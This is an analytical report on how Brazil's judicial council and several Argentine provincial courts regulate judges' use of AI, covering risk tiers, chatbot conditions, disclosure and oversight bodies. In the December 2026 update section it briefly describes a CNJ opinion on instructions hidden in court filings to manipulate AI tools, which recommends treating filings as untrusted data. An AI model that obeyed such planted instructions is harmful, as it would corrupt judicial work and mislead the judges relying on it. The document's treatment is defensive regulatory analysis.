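Drafting is harder to classify. The CNJ treats drafting supporting text for judicial acts as low-risk if the judge gives the instructions, especially on the merits, and decides the final version. But every judgment on the merits applies a rule to facts, and a system that does this on its own is high-risk. The risk level therefore depends on whether the judge or the system reached the conclusion. It is low if a judge tells a chatbot that a contract is void, explains why and asks for a draft, but high if the judge uploads the case file and asks for a ruling.

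The two drafts might read the same, and only the prompts would show the difference. Those prompts may no longer exist, because article 20 requires the generative AI that courts buy to have privacy protections, including the option not to store prompts. Not storing them protects litigants' data but makes a breach of the rules harder to prove.

The low-risk list also includes any task that prepares for a high-risk one. Read broadly, this would cover software that selects the passages of testimony a judge then weighs. Barboza and Buss (2026), in *Quem decide o que o juiz vê?*, argue that the resolution still does not control decisive stages of judging. For example, it classifies tools that search for precedents as low-risk, although a judge who can review every precedent a tool finds will not notice one it missed.

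### Assessment, audit and registration

The court that builds or buys a system must classify its risk, preferably during testing. Before it puts a high-risk system into use, it must document in plain language how the system works, take steps against bias, and set up automatic logs and explanations of results where technically possible. Where technically possible, it must also use training and test data that represent the people affected.

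High-risk systems also need an algorithmic impact assessment, a continuing analysis of their effects on fundamental rights. The court carries it out under guidelines from the National AI Committee, which the resolution created. Where possible, the public takes part, and representatives of the bar, the prosecution service and the public defenders follow the work and see the reports. The court must publish the conclusions in Sinapses. It must also audit high-risk systems regularly and review low-risk ones from time to time.

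Auditors do not necessarily get full access to the source code. The CNJ accepts other forms of transparency, which allows the use of proprietary products. However, articles 19 and 20 bar private or external generative AI from high-risk uses, so the heaviest duties fall mainly on systems the courts control.

A court that finds unlawful bias in an AI system must correct or suspend the system, and must abandon it if the bias cannot be removed. Courts have 72 hours to notify the committee of any adverse event, meaning an incident that harms a system's operation, data security or the service to the public.

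Courts must register low-risk AI systems in Sinapses, the judicial council's AI platform, before putting them into use, and high-risk systems before development begins. The council publishes a list of the registered systems on its website, with a plain description and the risk level of each. Electronic case systems must also show on their main screen which AI models they use. A litigant can therefore learn which AI systems a court has, but not whether anyone used them in a particular case.

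### The conditions for commercial chatbots

Article 19 allows judges and court staff to use generative AI available on the internet to help manage their work or support decisions. They should preferably use access that their court provides and monitors. If their court has no AI tool trained and customised for the judiciary, they may take out a private subscription or register an account.

The rule is less clear for courts that have their own tool. Paragraph 2 allows private subscriptions only where the court has no tool, which suggests that judges in other courts are not allowed to use them for their work. The word "preferably" in paragraph 1 suggests a softer rule. The stricter reading is more convincing, because paragraph 2 would otherwise have little purpose.

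A judge or staff member with a private subscription must meet five conditions:

1. They must complete training on the tool's limits, risks and proper use. The courts and their schools have to provide it.
2. They may use the tool only as support. The judge must guide, interpret, verify and review the output, and remains fully responsible for the decision and the information in it.
3. The provider must respect data protection and intellectual property rules, and may not use what court users type in for training or any other unauthorised purpose.
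4. They may not give the tool confidential or sealed material unless they anonymise it first, or technical and procedural safeguards effectively protect the data and the people concerned.
5. They may not use the tool for anything banned or high-risk.

The second condition combines the non-delegation rule with a verification duty. It also covers invented citations, since the judge is responsible for "the information" in the decision. Article 34 supports this condition by requiring court software to let the judge change anything AI produces.

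In June 2026, the CNJ's *Nota Técnica 0004183-33.2026.2.00.0000* (2026), an opinion on the security of court AI, warned that human supervision may become a formality where case volumes are high. According to the opinion, reviewers need logs, references to sources and warnings about suspect passages to catch errors. A consumer chatbot may offer few of these.

The third condition is difficult for an individual judge to check, because it depends on the provider's terms and on whether the provider follows them. The committee can check it centrally. It may evaluate commercial products, restrict a product to low-risk tasks or stop judges from using it, and revise its decision if the terms change.

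Article 30 also bars judges from sharing any data in the courts' custody, sealed or not, with a tool that trains on user data, unless they first anonymise or pseudonymise it. Colombia's ban on sharing non-public case data is stricter because it has no exception for private tools that do not train on the data.

### What the parties learn and what the court records

Resolution 615 does not require judges to disclose AI use in the text of a decision. Under article 19, paragraph 6, a judge who uses generative AI to help write a judicial act "may" mention it, and article 33 also leaves the choice to whoever signs the decision. The choice does not depend on how much of the text the AI produced.

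Other disclosure duties are mandatory, but they concern different information or a different audience:

| Information | Who receives it | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|
| AI helped write a particular decision | The parties, in the decision | No, the judge decides |
| AI helped write a particular decision | The court, through an automatic internal record | Yes |
| A judge or staff member uses a private AI subscription | The court, which passes on the information to the committee | Yes |
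| The court uses AI in services to the public | Lawyers, litigants and other outside users, through notices and guides | Yes |

The internal record is for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. The CNJ does not give parties a right to see the record for their own case. A court can automatically log the use of its own tool, but it cannot detect when a judge pastes text from a private chatbot. For private subscriptions, the court depends on what the judge or the head of the team reports, and the resolution leaves the details of that report to further regulation.

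Article 1 contains one argument for making disclosure optional. It provides that litigants will know about AI use "when applicable", without harm to the efficiency or credibility of judicial decisions. The CNJ evidently feared that routine notices would cast doubt on sound judgments. Readers would also learn little from a notice that covered both spelling correction and legal reasoning.

The case for a duty to disclose is stronger where AI helped with the substance of a decision, since parties cannot contest what they do not know about. An internal log does not help an appellant who cannot see it. The CNJ could have exempted minor uses and required disclosure of the rest. Leaving the choice to judges has produced little openness. According to CNJ data reported by Motta (2026) in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*, only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose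 their AI use.

### A sealed custody case

If a family judge wants to use a commercial chatbot to draft a custody ruling, the conditions on confidential data apply because Brazil's code of civil procedure seals custody cases.

Judges should use their court's own AI tool if it offers one. If it does not, they may subscribe to a chatbot once they have completed the training, as long as the provider does not train its models on what they type. They must also tell their court about the subscription.

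Spohr and Fontanela (2025), in *Uso da inteligência artificial pelo Poder Judiciário e a legalidade da Resolução*, read article 19 of the council's resolution as allowing private AI in sealed cases only with anonymised data or effective safeguards. Replacing names is not enough to anonymise a file, because the resolution defines anonymisation as removing any possibility of linking the data to an identifiable person, directly or indirectly. For example, a description of a seven-year-old with a rare illness whose father is the only dentist in a named town would still identify the family.

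The CNJ accepts technical and procedural safeguards as an alternative to anonymisation but does not specify what they are. A court that negotiates a contract with isolated storage and audit rights might be able to show that it has such safeguards, but a judge with an ordinary consumer account probably could not.

The rules depend on what the judge asks as much as on the data she enters. If she asks which parent should have custody, the chatbot has to weigh evidence and apply the law to the facts. Both are high-risk uses, so she may not use a private tool for them, even if the data are fully anonymous. Article 10 bans using any system, including the court's own, to rank the parents by personality to assess whose account is more plausible.

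Once the judge has decided the case herself, she may write down her findings and reasons, using neutral labels such as "parent A", and ask the chatbot to turn them into a draft. She must then check every statement and citation against the file and the original sources, and restore the names outside the chatbot. The court's internal system must record that she used AI, but she doesn't have to mention it in the ruling, so the parents may never find out.

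By that point, the chatbot has saved the judge some writing, but she has still had to decide the case herself. A judge with a heavy caseload may find the preparation slower than writing the ruling directly. That is a reason to expect some judges to skip steps, and for courts to provide their own secure tools.

### The National AI Committee

Resolution 615 gave the committee 14 full members and 13 alternates. They come from the CNJ and its staff, the different branches of the courts, the judges' schools, the judges' associations, the bar, the prosecution service, the public defenders and civil society. The president of the CNJ appoints them, and the CNJ's plenary elects the chair from the CNJ councillors on the committee.

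The CNJ's *Resolução nº 674, de 25 de março de 2026* (2026) removed the fixed numbers and raised the number of CNJ councillors from two to three, one of whom must be the councillor responsible for personal data. The CNJ's *Portaria nº 270 de 27 de agosto de 2025* (2025), as amended on 30 March 2026, lists 26 people, including alternates, but still only two councillors, Rodrigo Badaró (chair) and João Paulo Schoucair (vice-chair).

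Representatives of the bar, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society may speak but not vote, so the groups that represent people affected by court decisions cannot block anything, although Badaró is a lawyer. The full member for civil society, Natacha Moraes de Oliveira, is the Supreme Federal Court's secretary of technology and innovation. She may well know the subject better than most, but a senior court official is an odd choice to represent the public.

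The committee is formally advisory under the CNJ's *Portaria Presidência nº 166 de 23 de abril de 2026* (2026), which contains its internal rules. Its powers go well beyond advice. It can:

- set the criteria for risk assessment and move a system to another risk class;
- order a court to carry out an impact assessment;
- decide how often courts must audit their systems, and set deadlines for correcting faults;
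- evaluate commercial AI products and add rules for their use;
- authorise high-risk facial recognition or biometric analysis in advance.

It must also review the high-risk list at least once a year, publish an annual report and write a plain-language manual on generative AI for judges and staff. Most decisions need a simple majority of the voting members present, but those on commercial products, changes to the risk annex and moves to a higher risk class need an absolute majority of all voting members.

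The CNJ's plenary can confirm, change or take over any committee decision. The committee monitors breaches and can refer them to the competent body, but it has no disciplinary power. A judge who breaks the rules would answer to the court's own inspectorate or to the CNJ, which has already investigated a judge over fake case law generated by ChatGPT.

Outsiders' only effective way to challenge a system is to petition the committee to consider an audit. The bar, prosecutors and other qualified bodies may do this, and may see the system's impact assessments, if there are signs that it violates fundamental rights. Under the internal rules, if a petition comes from the bar, the prosecution service or the public defenders, the chair cannot dismiss it alone and must put any proposal to shelve it before the committee.

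The CNJ did not appoint the committee's first members until August 2025, after the resolution had taken effect. It adopted the committee's internal rules about a month after the courts' deadline for adapting existing systems. Badaró told Correio Braziliense (2026) that the first measure would be to train judges.

### Did the resolution need a statute?

Brazilian public bodies may do only what the law authorises. Under the usual view, an administrative act such as a CNJ resolution cannot create duties, bans or penalties that are not in a statute. Congress has not enacted the rules in Resolution 615, and a general AI bill, no. 2,338 of 2023, has proceeded separately.

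Spohr and Fontanela nevertheless consider the resolution lawful. They argue that it formalises internal procedures, creates no new rights or obligations, and reaffirms existing law, such as the data protection statute and the principle that judges decide cases. In their view, AI use beyond the resolution's limits might need a statute.

This defence understates what the CNJ did. The council imposed specific duties to register each system in Sinapses, report incidents within 72 hours and log AI-assisted drafts, and these are hard to see as mere reminders of older law.

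Ramos offers a better defence by classifying the resolution as an autonomous regulation, which rests directly on the constitution and does not have to implement a statute. The CNJ may issue such regulations on matters within its constitutional remit if they do not contradict a statute or enter a field that the constitution reserves to the legislature. On this view, the resolution can impose new duties on courts and judges because the constitution created the council to organise and supervise the judiciary.

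Supreme Federal Court case law partly supports this view but also limits it. In a challenge to CNJ rules on wiretaps, the court upheld an article listing what a judge's decision must contain. It struck down another that barred people from using the courts' out-of-hours service to request wiretap extensions, because only federal legislation may regulate procedure. Resolution 615 seems mostly permissible under that ruling, since it governs the courts' tools, records and data. A rule that voided every judgment containing undisclosed AI text would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge.

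The wiretap ruling also suggests that the CNJ could have made disclosure mandatory but chose not to. If the CNJ may prescribe some of the contents of a wiretap decision, it could probably also require judges to mention their use of AI in a decision.

### Can the council influence how judges reason?

Judges must decide cases independently, even of the body that supervises them. The jurist Lenio Streck, whose argument Ramos recounts, doubts that a council can use an administrative resolution to prescribe how judges interpret the law. He was discussing CNJ protocols that direct judges to consider gender and race. He accepts that the protocols address a serious problem, but fears that official preconceptions will compromise impartiality, and thinks better legal education would do more than a protocol.

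The concern has a precedent in the gender protocol, which began as a recommendation in 2022 and became mandatory in 2023. In February 2025 the CNJ censured a judge who had let a prosecutor make misogynistic remarks during a jury trial, citing his failure to follow the protocol, but suspended the penalty because he had retired on health grounds. Ramos calls the result "guided free conviction". Judges still decide for themselves, but institutional expectations, possible sanctions and concern for their reputation influence their decisions. He regards this as a legitimate effect of the council's work, not a breach of judicial independence.

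The objection has less force against Resolution 615. The gender protocol affects how a judge views the facts and parties, whereas the AI rules leave the judge free to reach any conclusion that the law and the evidence support. Article 10 comes closest to restricting the reasoning itself, because it bars judges from basing a decision even partly on AI predictions of reoffending drawn from personality or behaviour. Judges may still assess the defendant's conduct without the software.

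Ramos quotes the scholar Dal Pizzol, who argues that the CNJ overstepped in a 2016 resolution on court auctions by forcing judges to set auctioneers' fees and choose auctioneers in ways the statutes did not require. This is a fair warning about how the council makes rules, but it does not show that the AI rules have the same fault.

Ramos's more troubling point is that the resolution, by encouraging AI use, may lead judges to trust fluent drafts too readily and then look for reasons to agree with them. A rule against delegating decisions cannot easily prevent this, because a judge influenced in this way would honestly believe the decision was her own.

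The CNJ can organise support for judges, but the effects on the parties still depend on procedural law. Sampaio (2026) makes this distinction in *Processos estruturais* about another CNJ resolution, on cases that seek to reform whole institutions. The same logic applies to AI, so a party cannot have a judgment annulled merely because the judge ignored Resolution 615. The party would need to show a defect that the constitution or a procedural code recognises, such as the absence of reasons.

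### Changes up to December 2026

Resolution 674 deals with the committee's membership and did not change the rules on AI use. On 27 May 2026, the committee approved its first technical opinion, on instructions that someone might hide in a court filing to manipulate AI. The plenary unanimously ratified it on 9 June. The CNJ recommended that courts treat filings as untrusted data and note any hidden instruction in the case record. The opinion is guidance and leaves any sanction to the judge in the case.

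In November, the school for judges in the state of Rio de Janeiro published a manual on AI. *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that the manual allows AI to help at practically every stage of preparing a decision without express notice to the parties. The manual also confirms that courts must keep the internal record.

The state court of Amazonas had adopted a stricter rule in July. Júnior (2026), in *Uso de IA na justiça do Amazonas precisará ser declarado*, reports that judges, staff and other court workers there must declare when they use AI in decisions or in work that influences the content of decisions. Those who do not may face a notification, a warning or disciplinary proceedings. The court exempted instrumental uses such as correcting or translating text, writing organisational summaries and drafting routine procedural orders.

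The CNJ's rule and the Amazonas rule can coexist because the CNJ leaves judges to decide whether to disclose AI use in the text of a decision, while the Amazonas declaration goes into Projudi, the court's electronic case system. How much the parties gain from the declaration depends on whether they can see it there.

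## Protocols issued by Argentine provincial courts

Since August 2024, at least nine Argentine provincial high courts and the judicial council of the City of Buenos Aires have issued texts on AI. Argentina, unlike Brazil, has no council whose rules cover nearly every court. The texts borrow heavily from one another, so they mostly agree that a human must decide the case. They differ much more on whether staff need permission to use a chatbot and whether staff must tell the parties when they use one.

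### How a high court makes rules for its own staff

Each provincial high court in Argentina has the power to administer its province's judiciary, which Argentine lawyers call superintendence. The judges exercise this power by signing an *acordada* or *acuerdo*, an administrative order that does not settle a dispute or need a vote in the legislature. These orders can take effect quickly. Three judges signed the Superior Tribunal de Justicia de Río Negro's *Acordada N° 15/2024* (2024) on the morning of 1 October 2024, relying on powers in the provincial constitution and the law that organises the courts, and it took effect that day.

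A provincial high court's order binds people who work in the judiciary it runs. Private lawyers work outside it, so high courts tend to send them the AI rules without imposing duties on them.

Provincial high courts can still make some rules that bind lawyers. In the recitals to Resolution 1719/26, the Suprema Corte de Justicia de la Provincia de Buenos Aires (2026) lists its own earlier orders on electronic filings and on a register of electronic addresses. Lawyers must follow such rules to file anything. A high court could perhaps use the same power to add an AI declaration to its filing system. But the legislature later endorsed the address register by statute, which suggests that rules binding people outside the courts are safer with legislative support. New penalties for lawyers would almost certainly need a statute, and Chubut already has a draft procedural code with provisions on AI.

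### San Juan's protocol

San Juan's Court of Justice was among the first to adopt a protocol, through General Agreement 102/2024. World Law Group's *Argentina Approves Protocol for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a summary by the lawyer Milagros Denise Tallarico, describes the protocol as mandatory for everyone who works in the province's judiciary. Despite the summary's title, the protocol has no force elsewhere in Argentina.

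Staff may use generative AI for administrative and judicial tasks, including drafting legal texts, but may not leave decisions to it. Marval's *San Juan Approves Protocol for Using Generative AI*, a note by an Argentine law firm, adds that users must have a specific role and complete training from the court's IT directorate and judicial school. A person must always verify the AI's results.

San Juan requires staff to remove names, addresses, identification numbers and anything else that could identify a person before giving a document to an AI tool. They must also blur images and video, then check that the anonymisation worked. As the World Law Group describes it, the rule makes no exception for tools with good privacy terms, whereas Río Negro requires anonymisation only when a tool's privacy policy does not protect what users enter. San Juan's rule takes more time to follow, but clerks don't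 have to interpret a software company's terms of service.

The court based the protocol on its 2022 policy for computers and telecommunications, and several of the prohibitions could apply equally to office email. Staff may not use the tools for personal purposes, produce offensive or illegal content, falsify data, or enter systems without authorisation. The earlier policy may explain why the court emphasised supervising its employees. According to Marval, the judiciary monitors and audits use, staff must report security incidents, and those who break the rules face disciplinary sanctions or other measures under the law on the judiciary. Neither Marval nor the World Law Group mentions a duty to tell the parties that a court used AI.

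### Chubut's directives

The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, the province's high court, approved its *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025) on 1 April 2025, in Plenary Agreement 5435/2025. The directives consist of a short order and a longer annex. The order makes them binding by requiring, in its second article, that members of the judiciary follow them when they use generative AI in their official work.

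The annex is less consistently worded, but together with the order it creates a binding rule against delegating decisions to generative AI. Its second objective rules out any such delegation. Other passages are weaker. The first objective is to "recommend" measures against hallucinations, bias and overconfidence, and the closing paragraph states that courts should prohibit the delegation of decisions to automatic systems, without itself prohibiting it.

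Judges and staff may use AI to draft documents, summarise information and generate ideas. Trained professionals must review all output before it enters a case, to make sure it is correct, relevant and consistent with the law. Users should also compare answers with reliable sources. The high court did not specifically require anyone to open each cited ruling, although a reviewer would probably have to do so to confirm that a citation is correct.

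The rules on confidential data are looser than San Juan's. They call for strict protective measures, including anonymisation and secure platforms, but do not specify which platforms are secure or when a user must anonymise. The annex gives more practical advice on prompts, which should be clear, concise and detailed, with enough context for the tool to address the situation.

Chubut's judges modeled their directives on Río Negro's protocol and one from their own province's prosecution service. They left out Río Negro's requirement to ask permission before using AI. A judge in Chubut can therefore start using it immediately, but the court has no list of users and no body assigned to oversee them. The directives also do not require disclosure of AI use, although the recitals mention transparency as a value.

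The directives have no penalty clause either, but they have already had legal effects. In October 2025, a criminal appeals court in Esquel annulled a judgment in a ruling whose subjects, as listed in CIJur's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), include Agreement 5435. A later ruling in the same case, Poder Judicial del Chubut's *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*, describes the directives as a mandatory protocol.

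### What is already in force in Buenos Aires province

The high court of Buenos Aires, the country's most populous province, published a much longer text in June 2026. Resolution 1719/26 has nine articles, and the draft regulation attached to it has 33. Under article 5 of the resolution, the draft is only guidance until the Court approves a final version. Nothing in the resolution delays its other main provisions, which therefore took effect at once:

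- Article 4 created a Commission on AI Governance and Use, made up of the Court's secretariats for planning, IT and judicial services. The Court left most of its powers for later approval.
- Article 6 makes judges and staff fully responsible for any act they prepare with AI, and requires "substantive, effective and documented" control over the output.
- Article 7 reminds them that they may not delegate the outcome of a case, the weighing of evidence or the legal reasoning to AI.
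- Article 8 reminds them that the national data protection law, Law 25,326, applies when they process personal data with AI.

The last two articles restate existing law. Article 6 adds a requirement to document control, but the Suprema Corte de Justicia de la Provincia de Buenos Aires did not explain what the record should contain, where to keep it or who may see it. A cautious judge could use the draft's detailed disclosure rule as a model, since the Court offered the draft as guidance.

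The resolution set the consultation for 8 June to 8 July 2026, but two of the three judges signed after 8 June, the last of them on 19 June, and the Court registered the resolution that day. The judicial workers' union, the Asociación Judicial Bonaerense (2026), reports that the online form was announced on 23 June and that the Court extended the deadline to 8 August and then to 21 August. The consultation closed on 21 August, so sources that give 8 July are repeating the original date.

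The commission had to send the Court a report on the comments before 31 August. Unless the Court also moved that date, the commission had about ten days to deal with the last submissions and get an opinion from other secretariats of the Court. It is unclear whether the Court had approved a final regulation by December 2026.

### What the Buenos Aires draft would require

The draft would bind judges, staff, the judiciary's administrators and "auxiliaries of justice". It would bind suppliers only if their contracts provide for it. It does not list lawyers. It also does not define "auxiliaries of justice", which usually means people such as court-appointed experts, though some would extend the term to lawyers. Either way, the disclosure duty falls on "judicial operators", whom the draft defines as people in the Court's structure or acting under its authority.

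Like Brazil's rules, the draft sorts AI systems by risk. Low-risk systems handle administration, such as organising files, scheduling hearings, transcribing testimony, translating documents and correcting grammar. High-risk systems assist with judicial work itself, including interpreting rules, weighing evidence, predicting outcomes, analysing case law and proposing draft rulings. The draft lists analysing case law as high-risk, although Brazil's judicial council treats finding relevant precedents as low-risk.

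A high-risk system would need a favourable analysis of its likely effects on rights, a favourable report from the commission and the Court's express authorisation. The Court would also have to provide human supervision, give the parties a way to challenge the system's results, list the system in a public register and have a monitoring plan. Each system would begin with a pilot. Auditors would then examine it every six months, rather than once a year as for a low-risk system, and their reports would be public.

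The draft bans fully automated judicial decisions and any system that people cannot effectively supervise. It also bans the production of synthetic evidence, and expert reports in which the expert has not checked the method and taken personal responsibility for the conclusions. Software that predicts reoffending may not bind decisions about prison or release unless a statute expressly allows it and an independent audit supports it.

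Articles 18 and 26 of the draft are hard to reconcile. Article 18 allows high-risk systems to help weigh evidence and interpret the law once the Court has authorised them. Article 26 instructs users not to use AI when they weigh evidence, examine facts or solve substantive legal problems. If article 26 covers every tool, few of the systems described in article 18 could lawfully be used. The Court may have meant article 26 for chatbots and article 18 for systems it has approved, but the text does not make this distinction.

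Users would have to learn a tool's limits, check that the Court has authorised it, and consider whether something other than generative AI would do the job more reliably. They could not use free versions of general chatbots for judicial work, which would rule out the Cartagena judge's use of free ChatGPT 3.5. They would also have to check every citation, reference to a rule and piece of analysis against reliable sources before using it in a case.

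The draft would bar personal or confidential data from any public or commercial generative AI tool whose terms let the provider train on the data or let third parties see them. External tools that process confidential court data would also need anonymisation, encryption and data protection. Someone would have to read the terms of service, which San Juan's protocol does not require. The Court would authorise tools on the commission's proposal, so individual judges would not have to do all of that work themselves.

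The draft's most demanding rules concern disclosure. A judge who used a chatbot to write part of a ruling would have to state, in the ruling or the case file, which tool, model and company produced the text, on what date, for what purpose and how. Quotation marks, italics or other formatting would have to show exactly which words the AI wrote. The parties could then challenge those passages on appeal. The judge could not present text written entirely by AI as her own.

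This rule works best for text that a judge pastes in unchanged. It is harder to apply if the judge rewrites the paragraphs, or uses an argument from the chatbot but not its wording. The draft still requires her to explain what she used the tool for, but she would have no passage to mark.

The Court names Colombia's Agreement PCSJA24-12243 among its sources. It correctly attributes the agreement to the judicial council in the recitals, but wrongly attributes it to the Constitutional Court in the draft's definitions.

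The draft gives the Court several ways to deal with a faulty system, including suspending it or permanently withdrawing it. It contains no penalty for a person who breaks the rules, though ordinary disciplinary law could provide one once the regulation was final.

### The judicial workers' objections

The Asociación Judicial Bonaerense filed its comments on 6 August, both through the online form and in a separate, longer version, because the form limited each topic to 4,000 characters. The union was mainly concerned with jobs, participation, national control over technology, and the draft's standards on AI and cybersecurity.

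The union's basic labour complaint is that the new rules will reorganise people's work but include nothing about their rights. It wants retraining for those affected, consultation before any system goes into use, and a guarantee that AI will not lead to dismissals or staff cuts. The draft provides for training programmes but includes no job protections.

The union also objects that the draft makes workers answer for the reliability of tools they don't control. The objection is partly right. It is reasonable to hold a clerk responsible for checking that a ruling exists and supports the point, but she cannot check how a company trained its model or what it does with the data. Article 25 nevertheless directs every user to learn a tool's technical limits, known risks and terms of use. The commission could research these once for everyone.

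The draft classifies producing statistics, performance indicators and analyses of time limits as a low-risk use. The union rejects this as workplace surveillance. The draft refers to time limits in court proceedings, not to the output of individual employees, but in an office of four people the difference may be small. Adding a sentence that bars using such data to evaluate individuals would address much of the union's objection.

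The union opposes article 9 on security grounds, citing a leak of 15,000 records about judges and officials in October 2022 and another of employees' data in March 2025. The article requires the commission to promote AI agents, which are systems that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The union argues that agents operate without human control and give attackers more ways in. The first criticism is overstated, because the draft requires human supervision, traceability and audits for agents. The second is harder to dismiss, because the Court's IT staff would also have to secure any agent with access to case files.

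The union wants contracts to place every supplier under the regulation and Argentine jurisdiction, without exception. It points to United States laws, such as the CLOUD Act, that can give US authorities access to data held by American companies. Such laws could expose court files on a foreign provider's servers even if the provider never trains a model on them, so the draft's rule on training data would not prevent this.

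The union also asks the Court to prohibit using AI to interpret rules, weigh evidence or predict outcomes, which would remove the conflict between articles 18 and 26 of the draft. It wants the public register updated monthly instead of yearly, and impact analyses and pilots for all systems, not just high-risk ones. Requiring these analyses and pilots for a spelling checker would take a lot of work for little benefit.

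The union also asked for a seat on the commission. The draft lets the commission seek advice from unions, bar associations and universities, but gives them no vote. It is unclear whether the Court has replied to any of these points.

### San Luis and its built-in assistant

The Superior Tribunal de Justicia de San Luis' *Acuerdo N° 202-STJSL-SA-2024* (2024), dated 21 August, approved an AI programme built around Iurix Mind, a generative AI assistant inside the province's new electronic case system. The assistant combines language models with the contents of the case file and can draft court documents. The court planned to assess needs, train people, run a pilot in selected offices and then extend the tool to the whole judiciary. It included lawyers in the training and expected them to use the assistant too.

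The agreement contained few rules on use. The court reminded judges and officials that they remained responsible for decisions, that AI could not replace legal analysis, and that they had a duty to keep informed about the technology. Río Negro's general guidelines, issued six weeks later, repeated these reminders in very similar words.

In April 2026, the IT secretariat of the Poder Judicial de San Luis issued detailed rules, the *Directrices generales para el Uso Responsable y Ético* (2026). They fully authorise the assistant Iurix Mind because it works only with information the user is already allowed to see, and because the judiciary can trace and audit what it does. An ordinary chatbot account could not meet these conditions.

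Staff may use outside chatbots only in exceptional cases, with express authorisation requested by the responsible official. The provider's terms must clearly rule out training AI models on user data. Staff may use the tool only for general support, preliminary drafting, abstract analysis or training, and may enter only fictitious, anonymised or generic data. An annex explains how to switch off data sharing in Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok and Claude, and warns that Google keeps Gemini conversations for 72 hours even when sharing is off.

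This approach gives staff a reason to follow the rules. A clerk in San Juan must anonymise a case file before having AI summarise it, while a clerk in San Luis can ask the assistant in the system that already holds the file. The approach does less to prevent invented citations, because the file can supply the facts of a dispute but not necessarily the case law. The secretariat warns that the institutional assistant, like outside tools, may produce plausible falsehoods. Users must verify all relevant content with reliable sources.

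The arrangement also makes the court dependent on its supplier. The follow-up committee consists of the high court's judges, the IT secretariat and representatives of Unitech, the company involved in the programme. The committee sets the timetable, adjusts the programme and may evaluate its results, including its effect on the length of cases and on data protection. Unitech knows the system well and should be available to answer questions, but it has an obvious interest in a favourable evaluation. The case system also runs on Amazon's cloud, so an "institutional" system can still rely on machines outside the judiciary.

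The secretariat defines misuse to include entering real case data into outside tools, failing to verify results and basing a decision directly on AI output without effective human control, but it names no specific penalty. It also says the guidelines should not be read as unduly limiting judging or demanding impossible technical standards. That caveat would help a judge accused of checking too little.

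### Permission and disclosure compared

Río Negro and Jujuy both require authorisation, but their procedures differ. In Río Negro, users list the tools they plan to use on a form and promise to supervise them. The IT directorate reviews the form and the president of the court's computerisation committee approves it. Users don't have to specify a task, so one approval can cover a wide range of work. The Superior Tribunal de Justicia de Río Negro also advises staff not to use chatbots as search engines, and to avoid them for any subject in which they couldn't check the answer from their own knowledge.

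The Suprema Corte de Justicia de Jujuy's *Protocolo para el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), approved on 7 April, requires users to specify both the tool and the task in a request to the court's innovation laboratory, Inlab. Users also promise to share their results with Inlab. With Inlab's approval, Jujuy allows more uses than most provinces, including predictive analysis to support judges' decisions. The court must review the protocol at least every two years and may also change it after a national pilot, whose preliminary findings appear in UBA-IALAB and JUFEJUS's *Resultados Preliminares del Programa Piloto de Uso Estratégico y Responsable de IA* (2025).

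Santa Fe's 2025 guide to generative AI is a non-mandatory minimum standard for judges and civil defenders who ask to use the tools, according to *Guide to Best Practices for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in Universidad de los Andes' register of AI instruments.

The City of Buenos Aires has its own courts and judicial council, the Consejo de la Magistratura CABA. The council's first manual, Resolution 134 of 2025, was also guidance, and the council repealed it later that year, according to the Universidad de los Andes. A manual with a wider scope seems to have replaced it, covering both AI in general and generative AI, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Best Practices Manual for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The council reported in December 2025 that its AI standardisation committee had approved an update (Consejo de la Magistratura CABA, 2025).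 In July 2026, the committee agreed on a standard format for proposing AI tools and a competition for staff to submit their own (Consejo de la Magistratura CABA, 2026).

In the table, a dash marks a point that the law firms' summaries or the university's register do not address.

| Jurisdiction | Force and stated consequence | Permission to use AI | Duty to tell the parties | Case data | Oversight |
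|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Juan | Mandatory; disciplinary sanctions | Yes, for trained users with specific roles | – | Anonymise first | Monitoring and audits |
| Chubut | Mandatory; no penalty named | No | No | Anonymise and use secure platforms | None named |
| Buenos Aires province (draft) | Guidance until approved; no penalty for users | Yes, tool by tool | Yes, in detail | No confidential data in tools that may train on them | AI commission |
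| Río Negro | Mandatory; no penalty named | Yes, by user | No | Anonymise unless the tool's terms protect the data | Computerisation committee and IT directorate |
| Santa Fe | Guidance | On request | – | Security criteria | – |
| Jujuy | Mandatory; no penalty named | Yes, by tool and task | Yes, including in judgments | Anonymise or use pseudonyms | Inlab |
| San Luis | Mandatory; breach counts as misuse of official technology | Only for outside tools | No | Real data only in the built-in assistant | Committee that includes the supplier |
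| City of Buenos Aires | First manual was guidance | – | – | Data protection guidelines | AI standardisation committee |

A protocol's title doesn't reliably show whether it is binding. Neuquén's high court called its 2025 text "recommendations", yet the Universidad de los Andes lists it as mandatory for all judicial staff. Chaco's guide is more specific about permitted tools and, according to the Universidad de los Andes, includes a catalogue of them, so judges don't have to assess each product themselves.

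In Río Negro, the authorisation form goes only to the court's administrators, so litigants will not learn from it whether AI was used in their cases. The Suprema Corte de Justicia de Jujuy requires staff to give litigants this information.

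## AI duties in procedural codes and statutes

A procedural code, unlike a high court's protocol, can require lawyers as well as judges and clerks to check a chatbot's citations. The legislature must vote to add an AI duty to a code, but a breach of that duty can then have consequences within the case. A judge may order a correction, reject a filing or impose a fine, and a higher court may declare a judgment void.

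As of December 2026, no Argentine province was confirmed to have a duty on AI use in its procedural code, but high courts kept issuing protocols. La Pampa's high court approved one in October that requires judges and officials to verify AI output and identify documents prepared with AI, according to El Diario de La Pampa's *El STJ puso límites al uso de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

### What a code can attach to a breach

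Under article 57 of Argentina's federal code of civil and commercial procedure, if a filing lacks a required lawyer's signature, the court gives the party two days to supply it. If the party does not, the court treats the filing as never made. A legislature could adopt the same procedure for lawyers who fail to declare AI use.

Voiding a judgment is harder because Article 169 of the same code allows nullity only if a law expressly provides for it or the act lacks something indispensable to its purpose. Article 172 also requires anyone seeking nullity to identify the harm they suffered. A protocol is not a law in this sense, so a litigant who shows only that the judge ignored one would probably fail. A legislature could remove the doubt by expressly making nullity the consequence of a specific breach.

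| Consequence | Breach it suits | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Order to correct | Missing AI declaration; wrong reference number | Mostly the lawyer, through extra work |
| Rejection of the filing | Refusal or failure to correct | The client, who may miss a deadline |
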